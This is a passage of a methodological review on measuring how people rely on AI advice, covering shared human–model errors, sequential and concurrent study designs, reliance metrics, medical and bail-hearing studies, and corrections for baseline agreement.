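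Other evidence that models and students are drawn to the same wrong answers is weaker. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), which had language models play students of different abilities, reports that the simulated students' most popular wrong answer was also the real students' most popular on only 31% to 47% of questions. In medicine, *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT’s Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions* describes many cases in which ChatGPT chose a wrong answer that fewer than 5% of human users, and sometimes none, had picked. That study dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a model can make mistakes that almost no people make.

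### Shared failures in everyday reasoning

Questions about ordinary cause and effect can contain much stronger lures. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible completions. In one, a bowl of soup is on the table and somebody turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? The intended answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove, but both people and models often chose "warmer".

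Small changes of wording had large effects. When the scenario mentioned coffee, 79% of people gave the intended answer, compared with fewer than 1% when it mentioned stew. The task had two options, so people who merely found the question difficult would guess, and about half would be right. The stew result is far below 50%, which is clear evidence of a lure, something that draws people towards the wrong option.

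People were right 71% of the time. The model that resembled them most, gemma-4-12b, was right 61% of the time, and its performance across question types correlated with theirs at 0.89. When Studdiford and Lupyan repeated questions that a second group of 70 people had got wrong, those people tended to make the same mistakes again and even to justify them, so carelessness doesn't explain the human errors.

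Some of the agreement on "warmer" may come from a shared interpretation of the story instead of a shared error in reasoning. A reader may reasonably assume that someone who turns on a stove near a bowl of stew is about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the scenarios are somewhat ambiguous, and they asked only for the likelier completion.

### Does the overlap shrink as models improve?

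The more accurate an AI is, the fewer mistakes it can share with a person. An AI that is right on 99 of 100 tasks can share at most one. When tasks have two options and the AI is more accurate than the person, the overlap is greatest if the person also makes every mistake the AI makes. Their agreement rate is then $2p(1-q)$ higher than if their errors were independent, where $p$ is the person's accuracy and $q$ the AI's. For a person who is right 60% of the time, that is 12 percentage points with a 90% accurate AI and 1.2 with a 99% accurate one. The amount of overlap therefore hardly affects the agreement rate of a highly accurate AI, but it still determines what share of the AI's remaining errors an unaided person would also make.

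Error consistency, which measures overlap after correcting for accuracy, also falls. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with people must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. For the 60% accurate person, the highest possible value is 0.29 with the 90% accurate AI but only 0.03 with the 99% accurate one. A low score for a strong model is therefore poor evidence that its errors differ from people's.

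Some newer results suggest that strong models avoid common human mistakes. In the everyday reasoning test, DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, and both resembled people less than weaker models did because they avoided these mistakes.

More recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, Google DeepMind's test of elementary tasks (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Four people attempted each of 315 questions with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. Eighteen models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, answered the 136 of these questions that passed quality checks, along with variants of them. People were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and most accurate on questions about images (84%). The models averaged 98% on the first kind and 83% on the second. Across 19 finer categories, human and model accuracy correlated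 at −0.64, so the categories that people found harder tended to be easier for the models.

If people and models fail on opposite kinds of task, they will agree less than the formula predicts, but differences of this size lower agreement by less than one point. The choice of questions also affects how often their mistakes overlap. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had failed, and wanted failures that would surprise people. Their results show where current models still make elementary mistakes, but can't be used to estimate how often people and models make the same mistake on an ordinary mix of work.

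The evidence from puzzles with open answers is more mixed. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and draws the answer for a new grid. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) analysed errors by more than 1,700 people and two reasoning models, one of them at three levels of effort. People and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between human and model success rates across puzzles was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models.

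But the kinds of error were similar. For about half of the wrong answers, LeGris and colleagues found a small change to the correct rule that would produce exactly that answer. The most common change tied the rule to the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the rarest shape should turn red, but many people coloured the rightmost shape, which works for the first two examples and fails for the third. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 at telling human errors from those of model settings less accurate than people, but only 0.57 to 0.63 for more accurate settings. So the better models here made more human-like mistakes, although often on different puzzles from people.

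Vision tests also show no single trend. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people's errors on distorted images matched other people's more closely than almost any model's did. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found the same for every model it tested on reading charts. But on the visual grouping test in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), GPT-5's error agreement with people was 0.47, almost as high as the 0.49 among people. SigLIP-B/16 was the most accurate model at 84% but reached only 0.37, so accuracy alone is evidently a poor guide to how closely a model's mistakes match people's.

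### Why the mistakes coincide

Sometimes a person and an AI system make the same mistake because neither has the information that the task requires. For example, a dermatologist and a classifier trained only on images may both miss a skin cancer because it looks harmless. This can happen even if they reason in completely different ways.

Lures are easier to explain by training. Language models learn from human writing, which contains both people's misconceptions and discussions of them. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) found that models were moderately successful at predicting the wrong answer that students choose most often, and suggests that the models may have learned this from educational material. Studdiford and Lupyan tested which components of gemma-4-12b produce its human-like answers. When they switched off the components most sensitive to the particular objects in a scenario, the model's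 answers became much less human-like. Switching off components that tracked the abstract relationship had less effect. The model's human-like answers therefore seem to depend on associations with particular objects, such as stew and stoves. It is harder to establish whether people's answers come from a similar process, since nobody can run the same experiment on them.

People and AI systems can also make the same "mistake" when a question is ambiguous and both choose a reasonable interpretation that its author did not intend. LeGris and colleagues found that 1.7% of the human errors they could reproduce followed a rule that fitted every example and was arguably as valid as the official one. For the more accurate of the two models, the figure was 6.7%. Such flaws can be common in new tests. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of related questions and discarded 115 for faults that included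 ambiguity and wrong reference answers. They still attributed 244 of the 248 human errors on their original questions to the people who made them.

Errors in the answer key matter most when both parties are very accurate. Suppose a person is right on 90% of four-option questions and an AI on 95%, with independent and random errors. If the key is correct, they choose the same option on a third of the questions where both are marked wrong. If the key is wrong on three questions in every 100, that share rises to about 82%, because both usually give the true answer to those three questions and are marked wrong.

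Faulty keys could therefore explain part of the increase in matching errors that Kim and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found in more accurate models. As real errors become rarer, questions with faulty keys make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong. Experts can check for this by re-solving only the questions on which the person and the AI gave the same "wrong" answer, about three in every 100 in the example above.

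## What does asking for the person's own answer first reveal?

Because a match alone is weak evidence of influence, many researchers use the sequential design, which records the person's answer before the advice appears. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used it with 348 people in *More Isn't Always Better*. In one task, participants read a short profile from US census data, predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw predictions from one or more AI systems, each with a short explanation, and had to select the details that the explanation mentioned to show they had read it. They then answered and rated their confidence again. Comparing the two ratings can show an effect of the advice even when the answer stays the same.

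### Eight possible combinations

The first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Six of them occur in the 100-task example.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What the person did | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a right answer that the AI shared | 54 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Dropped a right answer that the AI shared | 0 |
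| Wrong | Right | Right | Switched to the AI's right answer | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Kept a wrong answer against right advice | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a mistake that the AI shared | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Dropped a mistake that the AI shared | 0 |

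Researchers give these combinations different names, some of them misleading. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) lists three sets of names. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is called "appropriate reliance" in one set, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third, even though the person has not relied on the AI too much. Anyone comparing studies should therefore check which combinations each one counted.

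When a question has more than two options, the table hides one kind of reliance. Someone who switches from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer given by the AI has followed its advice, but the table puts this case in the same row as those where the person and the AI gave the same wrong answer from the start.

### Measuring how often people switch, and when

The agreement fraction, 79% in the example, counts every task on which the person's final answer matches the AI's, including those on which they agreed from the start. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer, here 21 of 42, or 50%.

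Neither measure depends on who was right, so Schemmer and colleagues divide the disagreements into two groups. When the person's first answer is wrong and the advice is right, *relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice. When the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, *relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer. In the example, relative AI reliance is 18 of 36 and relative self-reliance is 3 of 6, so both are 50%.

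Two other people could have the same first answers, and switch just as often, but choose different moments to do it.

| | Person in the example | Better choice of switches | Worse choice of switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (of 36) | 18 | 21 | 15 |
| Switches to wrong advice (of 6) | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Agreement fraction | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 58% | 42% |
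| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 81% | 69% |

The person in the example switches to the AI's answer half the time, whether the AI is right or wrong. Their accuracy still rises from 60% to 75%, because the AI is right in 36 of the 42 disagreements. So an improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that the person can tell right advice from wrong. A better test is to compare how often they switch to right advice with how often they switch to wrong advice. The second rate is 100% minus relative self-reliance.

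This comparison changes the meaning of some published results. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Among those who saw the AI's advice without explanations, people whose first answer was wrong switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance). People whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But people switched to wrong advice the other 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. They seem to have been reluctant to switch in general, with little sense of when they should.

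When the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction, participants switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time. This is some evidence that the highlights helped them tell right advice from wrong, though the increase in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant. Explanations can also raise appropriate reliance scores without helping people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on whether people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

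Relative self-reliance is hard to measure when the AI is accurate. In the 100-task example, it is calculated from six tasks, so its standard error is about 20 percentage points. If the AI were right 99% of the time, with independent errors, a person who is right 60% of the time would correctly disagree with it on fewer than one task in 100. Collecting 50 such cases would take more than 8,000 tasks.

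Researchers often avoid this problem by choosing cases that the AI gets wrong. The AI in the hotel experiment was 86% accurate overall, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews half of which it got right. This gives more precise estimates, but participants who notice the errors have good reason to follow the AI less than its ordinary users would.

### Weight of advice for numerical estimates

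When the answer is a number, people often move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure this movement with the *weight of advice*:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose somebody values a house at €300,000, sees an AI's estimate of €400,000 and settles on €325,000. She has moved a quarter of the way to the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had kept her estimate, 1 if she had adopted the AI's, and −0.25 if she had moved away from the advice, to €275,000. Some researchers use absolute values in the numerator and denominator, so moving away also gives 0.25 and can be mistaken for reliance on the advice.

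The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If she had started at €400,000, the formula would divide by zero. If she had started at €399,000 and then lowered her estimate to €395,000 after another look at the photographs, the weight would be −4. Averaging that case with nine cases at 0.25 gives −0.18, which wrongly suggests that she usually moved away from the AI's advice. A more stable method is to divide her total movement towards the advice by the total distance between her first estimates and the advice. If the other nine cases all resemble the first, this gives about 0.25.

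When a question has two possible answers and the person's first answer differs from the AI's, the weight of advice is 1 if the person switches to the AI's answer and 0 if they keep their own. Its average over these disagreements is the fraction in which the person switched. If the person's first answer matches the AI's and they keep it, the weight is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

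### What happens when the AI agrees from the start

Schemmer and colleagues exclude every task where the person's first answer matches the AI's, whether or not the person later changes it. If the answer stays the same, reliance is impossible to detect. A person who changes it is following neither their first judgement nor the advice, so it is doubtful whether "reliance" describes what they did.

The exclusion is sensible for a measure of switching, but it removes 58 of the 100 tasks in the example, and the AI may have affected those too. A doctor who thinks an X-ray shows no fracture might normally order another scan to be sure. If the AI also finds no fracture, she may send the patient home without one. Her answer is the same before and after the advice, but the patient's treatment is different. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people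 scrutinise its reasoning less.

It is usually reasonable to become more confident when the AI agrees. The person in the example is right on 60% of all tasks, but on 93% (54 of 58) of those where the AI gives the same answer. If the person made every mistake the AI makes, the two would agree on 70 tasks and be right on 60 of them, or 86%. The more their errors overlap, the less extra confidence agreement justifies. When both are wrong, agreement may stop the person from checking an answer they would otherwise have corrected.

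### Influence in four medical studies

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, applied a wider set of measures to four studies in which clinicians diagnosed cases, saw an AI's advice and answered again. They count 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, about 12,000 of them from the endoscopy study. The main measures take these values in the 100-task example:

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
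|---|---|---|
| Deference strength | Switches to the AI's answer as a share of all recommendations | 0.21 |
| AI decision impact | Odds of a right final answer divided by the odds of a right first answer | 2.0 |
| Influence index | Chance-corrected agreement with the AI after the advice, minus the same before it | 0.42 |
| Self-anchoring bias | Odds of keeping a wrong answer against right advice, divided by the odds of switching from a wrong answer to right advice | 1.0 |
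| Automation bias | Odds of switching from a right answer to wrong advice, divided by the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice | 1.0 |

For the two bias measures, an event that occurs $a$ times in $N$ recommendations has odds of $a/(N-a)$. Campagner and colleagues equate deference strength with the switch fraction, but that fraction is 21% here instead of 50% because its denominator includes the tasks on which the person and the AI initially agreed.

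Only AI decision impact measures whether answers improved. The influence index counts movement towards the AI's answer, whether or not that answer is correct, and it also depends on the mix of answers. Its value of 0.42 is calculated with kappa and assumes that "yes" is correct for half the tasks. If "yes" were correct for all of them, the same switches would give 0.30.

| | Endoscopy | ECG | X-ray | MRI |
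|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in the study | 274 | 21 | 7 | 12 |
| AI accuracy | 80% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Final agreement | 81% | 79% | 72% | 71% |
| Deference strength | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| AI decision impact | 1.21 | 1.61 | 2.00 | 1.06 |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 6.94 |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

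(The clinicians in the four studies add up to 314, slightly fewer than the stated total.)

Agreement was highest in endoscopy, where the advice improved decisions only a little. It was about nine points lower for X-rays, where the odds of a right answer doubled with advice. The X-ray result comes from seven orthopaedists and 12 images, so the size of that improvement is uncertain, but the contrast shows that agreement is a poor guide to how much advice helps.

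The MRI study shows that high agreement can instead come from both parties being accurate. The radiologists were right on 79% of knee scans before seeing any advice, and the simulated AI was right on 80%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 67% of scans without any advice. Final agreement was 71%, so the advice can't have added much. The overall influence index of 0.00 is hard to reconcile with the scores of 0.04 to 0.15 for the separate expertise groups, but those scores are also low.

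Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists overlooked correct advice too often and suggest telling them more about what the technology can do. "Bias" seems too strong a word for this behaviour. When a radiologist and an AI are almost equally accurate and make independent errors, the AI is right in only about 52% of their disagreements. A radiologist who keeps her own answer therefore loses little accuracy on average, unless something about the scan suggests that the AI is right.

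In two of the studies, the AI's advice had much more influence on less experienced readers. Novices who read ECGs with advice alone switched to the AI's answer on 25% of recommendations, compared with 6% for experts. The influence index was 0.41 for novices and 0.13 for experts, and AI decision impact was 2.07 for novices and 1.13 for experts. For X-rays, residents and sub-specialists both ended with 74% agreement, but residents had switched to the AI's answer on 27% of recommendations and sub-specialists on 13%. AI decision impact was 3.29 for residents and 1.27 for sub-specialists. In endoscopy, trainees switched only slightly more than specialists (9% against 7%), and both groups improved by the same small amount. In the MRI study, advice without explanations had an impact of 1.15 on specialists and 1.03 on sub-specialists, neither clearly different from no effect.

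People who were more influenced by the AI did not always make better decisions. The X-ray readers with low average confidence had the highest influence index of any group in the four studies (0.46). Their AI decision impact was 0.92, which suggests slightly worse decisions, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an improvement.

Campagner and colleagues also try to include tasks where the person and the AI agree from the start. Their measure of *appropriate reliance* gives credit for every right final answer after a disagreement. If both start with the same right answer, the person gets credit only if their confidence rises after the advice. If both start with the same wrong answer, the person gets credit for abandoning it or becoming less confident in it. *Appropriate influence* corrects this score for chance, so that 0 is the level expected without influence and 1 is perfect. Appropriate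 reliance was 0.52 for ECGs, 0.51 for endoscopy, 0.46 for X-rays and 0.28 for MRI scans. Appropriate influence ranged from 0.04 for ECGs to −0.59 for MRI scans.

These scores make clinicians look worse than they were. A radiologist who is already certain of a right answer can't become more confident, so she gets no credit when the AI agrees. Suppose confidence changes in the desired direction on half of the 58 initial agreements in the 100-task example. The person then scores 0.50, and even someone who handled all 42 disagreements perfectly would score only 0.71. The MRI scores may be low partly because experts were confident from the start.

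The ECG study provides weak support for another conclusion, that explanations were insufficient or even counterproductive. Participants saw an explanation only after seeing the AI's diagnosis and revising their answers, so many of those willing to switch had already done so. A cardiologist had also deliberately made 40% of the explanations wrong or not fully relevant.

### Does answering first change what people do next?

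Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice may change the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure. Someone who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to back down, or may have found good reasons for it while working on the case. Schemmer and colleagues raise this objection to their own experiment and suggest that it may explain why participants followed so little of the correct advice. They regard their measures as an approximation of how people behave when they are not asked to answer first.

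Some experiments support the objection. Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that people who answered first were less likely to follow wrong advice. In Fogliato and colleagues' study of dog X-rays, radiologists who answered first revised only about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. They also reported fewer of the findings the AI marked as present than those who saw the AI's answers from the start.

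The software marked a finding with a red triangle when its confidence reached 60%. Findings just above and just below that level differed little except for the triangle, so comparing them gives a more specific test.

| AI's confidence that the finding is present | Concurrent group reported it | Sequential group reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65%, triangle | 48% | 40% |

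The share of findings reported rose by 28 points in the concurrent group and 15 in the sequential group. The larger increase suggests that the triangles had more influence on people who saw them from the start. But the sequential group changed very few answers after seeing the triangles, so some of its 15-point increase probably reflects real differences between the X-rays rather than the triangles' influence.

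The effect was concentrated in non-critical findings. When the AI marked one of these, the concurrent group reported it 76% of the time and the sequential group 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into diagnosing critical findings themselves. The comparison needs confirmation because they made it only after seeing the main results and the study had 19 participants.

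Other experiments found little or no effect. Fogliato and colleagues report that their own earlier study detected neither stronger anchoring on the AI's answer nor a difference in performance between the two designs. They also cite Green and Chen, who found that answering first improved overall accuracy only marginally. Participants in both studies were lay people, like those of Buçinca and colleagues, so expertise alone can't explain the different results.

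The results conflict less than they seem to, because some concern reliance and others accuracy. If answering first makes people less willing to follow both right and wrong advice, it can change reliance considerably while accuracy stays about the same. Fogliato and colleagues found this pattern for the radiological findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least. When the AI was right, 96% of answers were right among radiologists who saw its advice from the start, compared with 94% among those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. The AI was right about 94% of the time overall. At that rate, answering first reduces overall accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points through cases where the AI is right and increases it by about 0.2 points through cases where the AI is wrong.

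Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, points out a similar trade-off in a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, which varied how long people had to consider an AI's prediction. In conditions where people followed wrong predictions less often, they also followed right ones less often. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the AI was about as accurate as the people. Collins objects to calling it a bias when participants followed the AI, since the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate. The objection is fair, and it also applies to asking people to answer first. A procedure that makes people follow wrong advice less often doesn't necessarily improve their judgement, and it may leave them worse off if the AI is accurate.

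Answering first may make people less open to advice from other people as well as from AI. In the dog X-ray study, radiologists who disagreed with the AI were less likely to want a colleague's opinion if they had already committed to an answer. They requested second opinions on only about 1% of findings, so the result is tentative.

Sequential experiments therefore probably underestimate how much people rely on the AI when they see its answer straight away. A small difference in agreement can correspond to a larger difference in switching. If the person in the 100-task example agreed with the AI on six more tasks when the advice appeared from the start, final agreement would rise from 79% to 85%, while the switch fraction would rise from 50% to 64%, with 27 adopted answers instead of 21. A concurrent experiment can't measure those switches directly, so Tejeda and colleagues, who compared the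 two designs, estimated them with a statistical model.

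## How can reliance be estimated when the person's own answer is never recorded?

In ordinary use, people often see an AI's answer before they have settled on their own, as when hospital software marks a shadow on a scan as the scan opens, so their unaided answers are never recorded. Researchers can still estimate how often people switched to the AI's answer across many cases if they know how often unaided answers match it.

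### Correcting for baseline agreement

Let $B$ be baseline agreement and $a$ the chance that a person adopts the AI's answer when their own would have been different. A share $B$ of final answers would match the AI's without any advice. Of the remaining $1-B$, a fraction $a$ become matches because the person switches. Observed agreement is therefore

$$A = B + (1-B)a \qquad\text{and so}\qquad a = \frac{A-B}{1-B}$$

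In the 100-task example, $A$ is 0.79 and $B$ is 0.58, which gives $a = 0.21/0.42 = 0.5$. This equals the switch fraction a sequential experiment would record, but the calculation uses no first answers from the people who saw the advice.

The result depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline agreement | Switching implied by 79% final agreement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 58% |
| 58% | 50% |
| 65% | 40% |
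| 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 16% |
| 79% | 0% |

If the person tends to fail on the same tasks as the AI, so that baseline agreement is 70%, the same 79% implies that they switched in only 30% of disagreements. If a researcher doesn't know the baseline but knows that the two accuracies are 60% and 90%, they can still estimate a range. With two options, baseline agreement must be between 50% and 70%, so the switching rate must be between 30% and 58%.

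A group that does the same tasks without advice gives a better baseline, but the estimate is still noisy. With 100 tasks done with advice and another 100 without it, the standard error of $a$ is about 11 percentage points.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) provides real figures from an experiment in a Wisconsin court. At each hearing, a judge either required cash bail or released the arrested person on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. A scoring system based on age and criminal history produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge received it only in a randomly selected subset.

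| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions matching the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matches when the system recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Matches when the system recommended a signature bond | 85% | 89% |

The counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report give an estimate for $a$ of 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.31. The judge's decisions matched about three-quarters of the recommendations, but seeing a recommendation changed fewer than one in five of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it. Raw agreement rates can be misleading, as the last two rows show. Agreement was far higher for signature bonds than for cash bail, mainly because the judge usually chose signature bonds anyway. The estimated switching rates are 23% towards signature bonds and 15%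 towards cash bail, and sampling error could easily account for the difference.

Economists use the same formula to study advertising, news and political campaigns. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the *persuasion rate* as the share of people who act when they receive a message, among those who would not have acted without it. They also consider cases where researchers know who received a newspaper subscription but not who read the paper. In those cases, if the message never discourages anyone from acting, the formula gives the lowest persuasion rate that fits the data. Similarly, if the judge left some of the recommendations unread, the effect of reading one may be larger than 19%.

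### A model that predicts the missing answer

A single baseline for all people and tasks can't show when someone switches from their own answer to the AI's. Tejeda and colleagues developed a model that estimates a separate baseline for each person on each task. It needs some trials without advice to estimate each person's ability and each task's difficulty.

The first part is an *item-response model*, a standard tool for analysing exams. If $\theta$ is the chance that a person answers a task correctly without help, then

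$$\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = s k - d$$

where $k$ is the person's ability, $d$ is the task's difficulty and $s$ is how sharply the task separates stronger people from weaker ones. With $k = 1$, $s = 1$ and $d = 0.6$, for example, $\theta$ is about 60%. The model can make this prediction even if the person has only ever seen the task with the AI's answer beside it, because other people have done the task unaided and the person has done other tasks unaided.

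Next, the model predicts which answer the person would have given. In the model, they choose the right answer with probability $\theta$ and are otherwise equally likely to choose any of the $L-1$ wrong ones. The model also predicts whether they would have felt low, medium or high confidence, using the relationship between confidence and accuracy in their unaided trials.

The last part describes what happens when the AI's answer appears. If the person's own answer is the same, they keep it. If it is different, they switch with probability $a$. When the AI is right, the chance that the final answer matches it is

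$$\theta + (1-\theta)a$$

When the AI is wrong, the person's chance of reaching its particular wrong answer alone is $b = (1-\theta)/(L-1)$, and the chance of a final match is

$$b + (1-b)a$$

These apply the same basic correction, with $\theta$ or $b$ as the baseline. Suppose a task has 16 options, the person would be right 60% of the time alone, and $a$ is 0.5. If the AI is right, the final answer matches it 80% of the time. If the AI is wrong, the person would reach its wrong answer alone only 2.7% of the time ($b$), and the final answer matches it 51% of the time. Almost every match with a wrong answer therefore seems to come from a switch. On a two-option task, such a match is much weaker evidence of a switch, because the person would reach the AI's wrong answer alone 40% of the time.

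The model allows $a$ to vary between tasks by estimating a separate value for each AI system at each combination of three levels of human confidence and four levels of AI confidence. Individuals can differ from the group average, but the model uses the whole group's behaviour to make estimates more stable for people with little data.

To test it, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to sort noisy images into 16 categories, such as dog, clock and aeroplane. Each participant worked with one of three AI systems, whose accuracy was below, near or above the human average. In the concurrent experiment, 60 people each saw 192 images with the AI's predictions displayed and 64 without. The display shaded each category according to the AI's confidence in it. Another 75 people took part in a sequential experiment.

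The switching rates the model inferred from the concurrent experiment followed the same pattern as those observed in the sequential one. In both, people switched more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when the AI was more accurate overall. Final accuracy was also similar, at 57%, 62% and 68% for the three systems in the concurrent experiment and 56%, 61% and 65% in the sequential one.

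This is good evidence that the model can identify the circumstances in which people rely on an AI, but weaker evidence for the exact rates. Tejeda and colleagues claim only a qualitative match, and the two experiments used different people. Answering first may also make people less willing to switch, so the sequential rates are an imperfect standard. On held-out data, the model somewhat underestimated how much the AI improved people's accuracy.

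The conditions also favoured the method. Participants saw the right answer after every image, so they could learn how far to trust the AI, and most people can judge how well they recognise a dog. A doctor who finds out months later, or never, whether a diagnosis was right may be much less consistent about when to rely on an AI.

### How failed assumptions distort the estimate

The model accounts for tasks that are hard for both parties by estimating the difficulty of each one. This matters in the image experiment, where human and AI confidence were positively correlated (0.28 to 0.47 across the three systems). However, the model doesn't account for shared lures, the wrong answers that attract both people and AI systems. It assumes that people's errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers, but a noisy picture of a dog, for example, probably looks more like a cat than a keyboard.

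Suppose again that a person is right 60% of the time on a 16-option task, but that half of their errors match the AI's wrong answer. Their true baseline when the AI is wrong is 20%, while the model's estimate is 2.7%.

| True switching rate | Matches with wrong AI answers | Switching rate the model infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 18% |
| 20% | 36% | 34% |
| 50% | 60% | 59% |

The first row describes someone who ignores the AI, yet seems to adopt 18% of its mistakes. The error disappears when the AI is right, because the baseline is then the person's chance of being right. So if a researcher estimated the two rates separately, someone who switched 20% of the time whether the AI was right or wrong would seem to follow wrong advice much more readily than right advice. A model that combines right and wrong advice, as this one does, reduces the error, but the error would still be largest where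 the AI is often wrong, which is normally where its confidence is low.

The obvious remedy is to count how often unaided people choose the AI's answer on each task, instead of deriving this from their accuracy, but that takes a lot of data. In the image experiment, a typical image had 15 unaided answers. If 20% of unaided people would choose the AI's answer, an estimate of that share from 15 answers would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

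The model also assumes that people form their own answer before they consider the AI's. Suppose the person in the 100-task example accepts the AI's answer unread on 50 tasks and solves the other 50 without ever changing their mind. Their answers then match the AI's on 79 tasks, the 50 they accepted and 29 of the others. The correction again gives 0.5, but this person relied on the AI for 50 tasks. Someone who solved every task first and then switched in half of the disagreements would have relied on it for 21, and we couldn't tell these two people apart from their final answers.

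Some recent experiments suggest that many people don't form their own opinion before considering the AI's. *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary affected people's ratings more when they saw it before user reviews than after. The reviews had about the same effect whether people saw them first or second. One plausible explanation is that people who start with the AI's view use it to interpret whatever they read next. If so, they may never form a separate opinion for the AI's to replace.

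Some people may have had no answer before they saw the AI's. In one comparison in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no money at stake withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% of the time with it. The basic correction can count "I don't know" as an unaided answer that doesn't match the AI's, but its estimate then combines people who replaced an answer with people who would have given none. The image model can't represent withheld answers because it assumes that anyone who doesn't choose the right label chooses a wrong one. Participants also overrode the AI more often when they were paid for accuracy, so a switching rate from an experiment that pays for accuracy may be too low for everyday use.

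The estimate also assumes that having an AI available doesn't change how well people work on their own. They might try less hard when they know an answer is coming. If the person's own answers in the 100-task example became pure guesses, they would match the AI's on only 50 tasks, and the person would have to switch in 58% of disagreements, instead of 50%, to reach 79 matches. Practice with the AI could instead teach the person to answer more like it. If their own answers then matched on 65 tasks, switching in 40% of disagreements would be enough. Either way, the comparison with unaided people would still correctly show that the AI's presence added 21 matches, but not how many matches came from switching.

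*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes *unassisted* decisions, made where no algorithm is in use, from *active* decisions, made by people who use an algorithm but receive no recommendation in the case at hand. An organisation can measure active decisions by withholding the AI's answer in a random selection of cases. If the system withheld answers only in difficult cases, users could infer from a missing answer that the case was difficult.

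Finally, an average switching rate may not describe any individual. If half of a group followed the AI on everything and the other half ignored it, the group would also agree with it on 79% of tasks. *Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024) therefore models decision-makers as a mixture of types that rely on AI in different ways. This model predicted people's decisions better than the alternatives tested.

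### People who move away from the AI's answer

Both the basic correction and the model of Tejeda and colleagues assume that nobody drops an answer because the AI gives it too. But people who distrust a system, or feel pushed by it, may do that. If the person in the example abandoned 5% of the 58 answers that matched from the start, the true switching rate would be 57%, not the estimated 50%. In general, the estimate is too low by $rB/(1-B)$, where $r$ is the share of initial matches that people abandon and $B$ is baseline agreement, so the error grows with baseline agreement.

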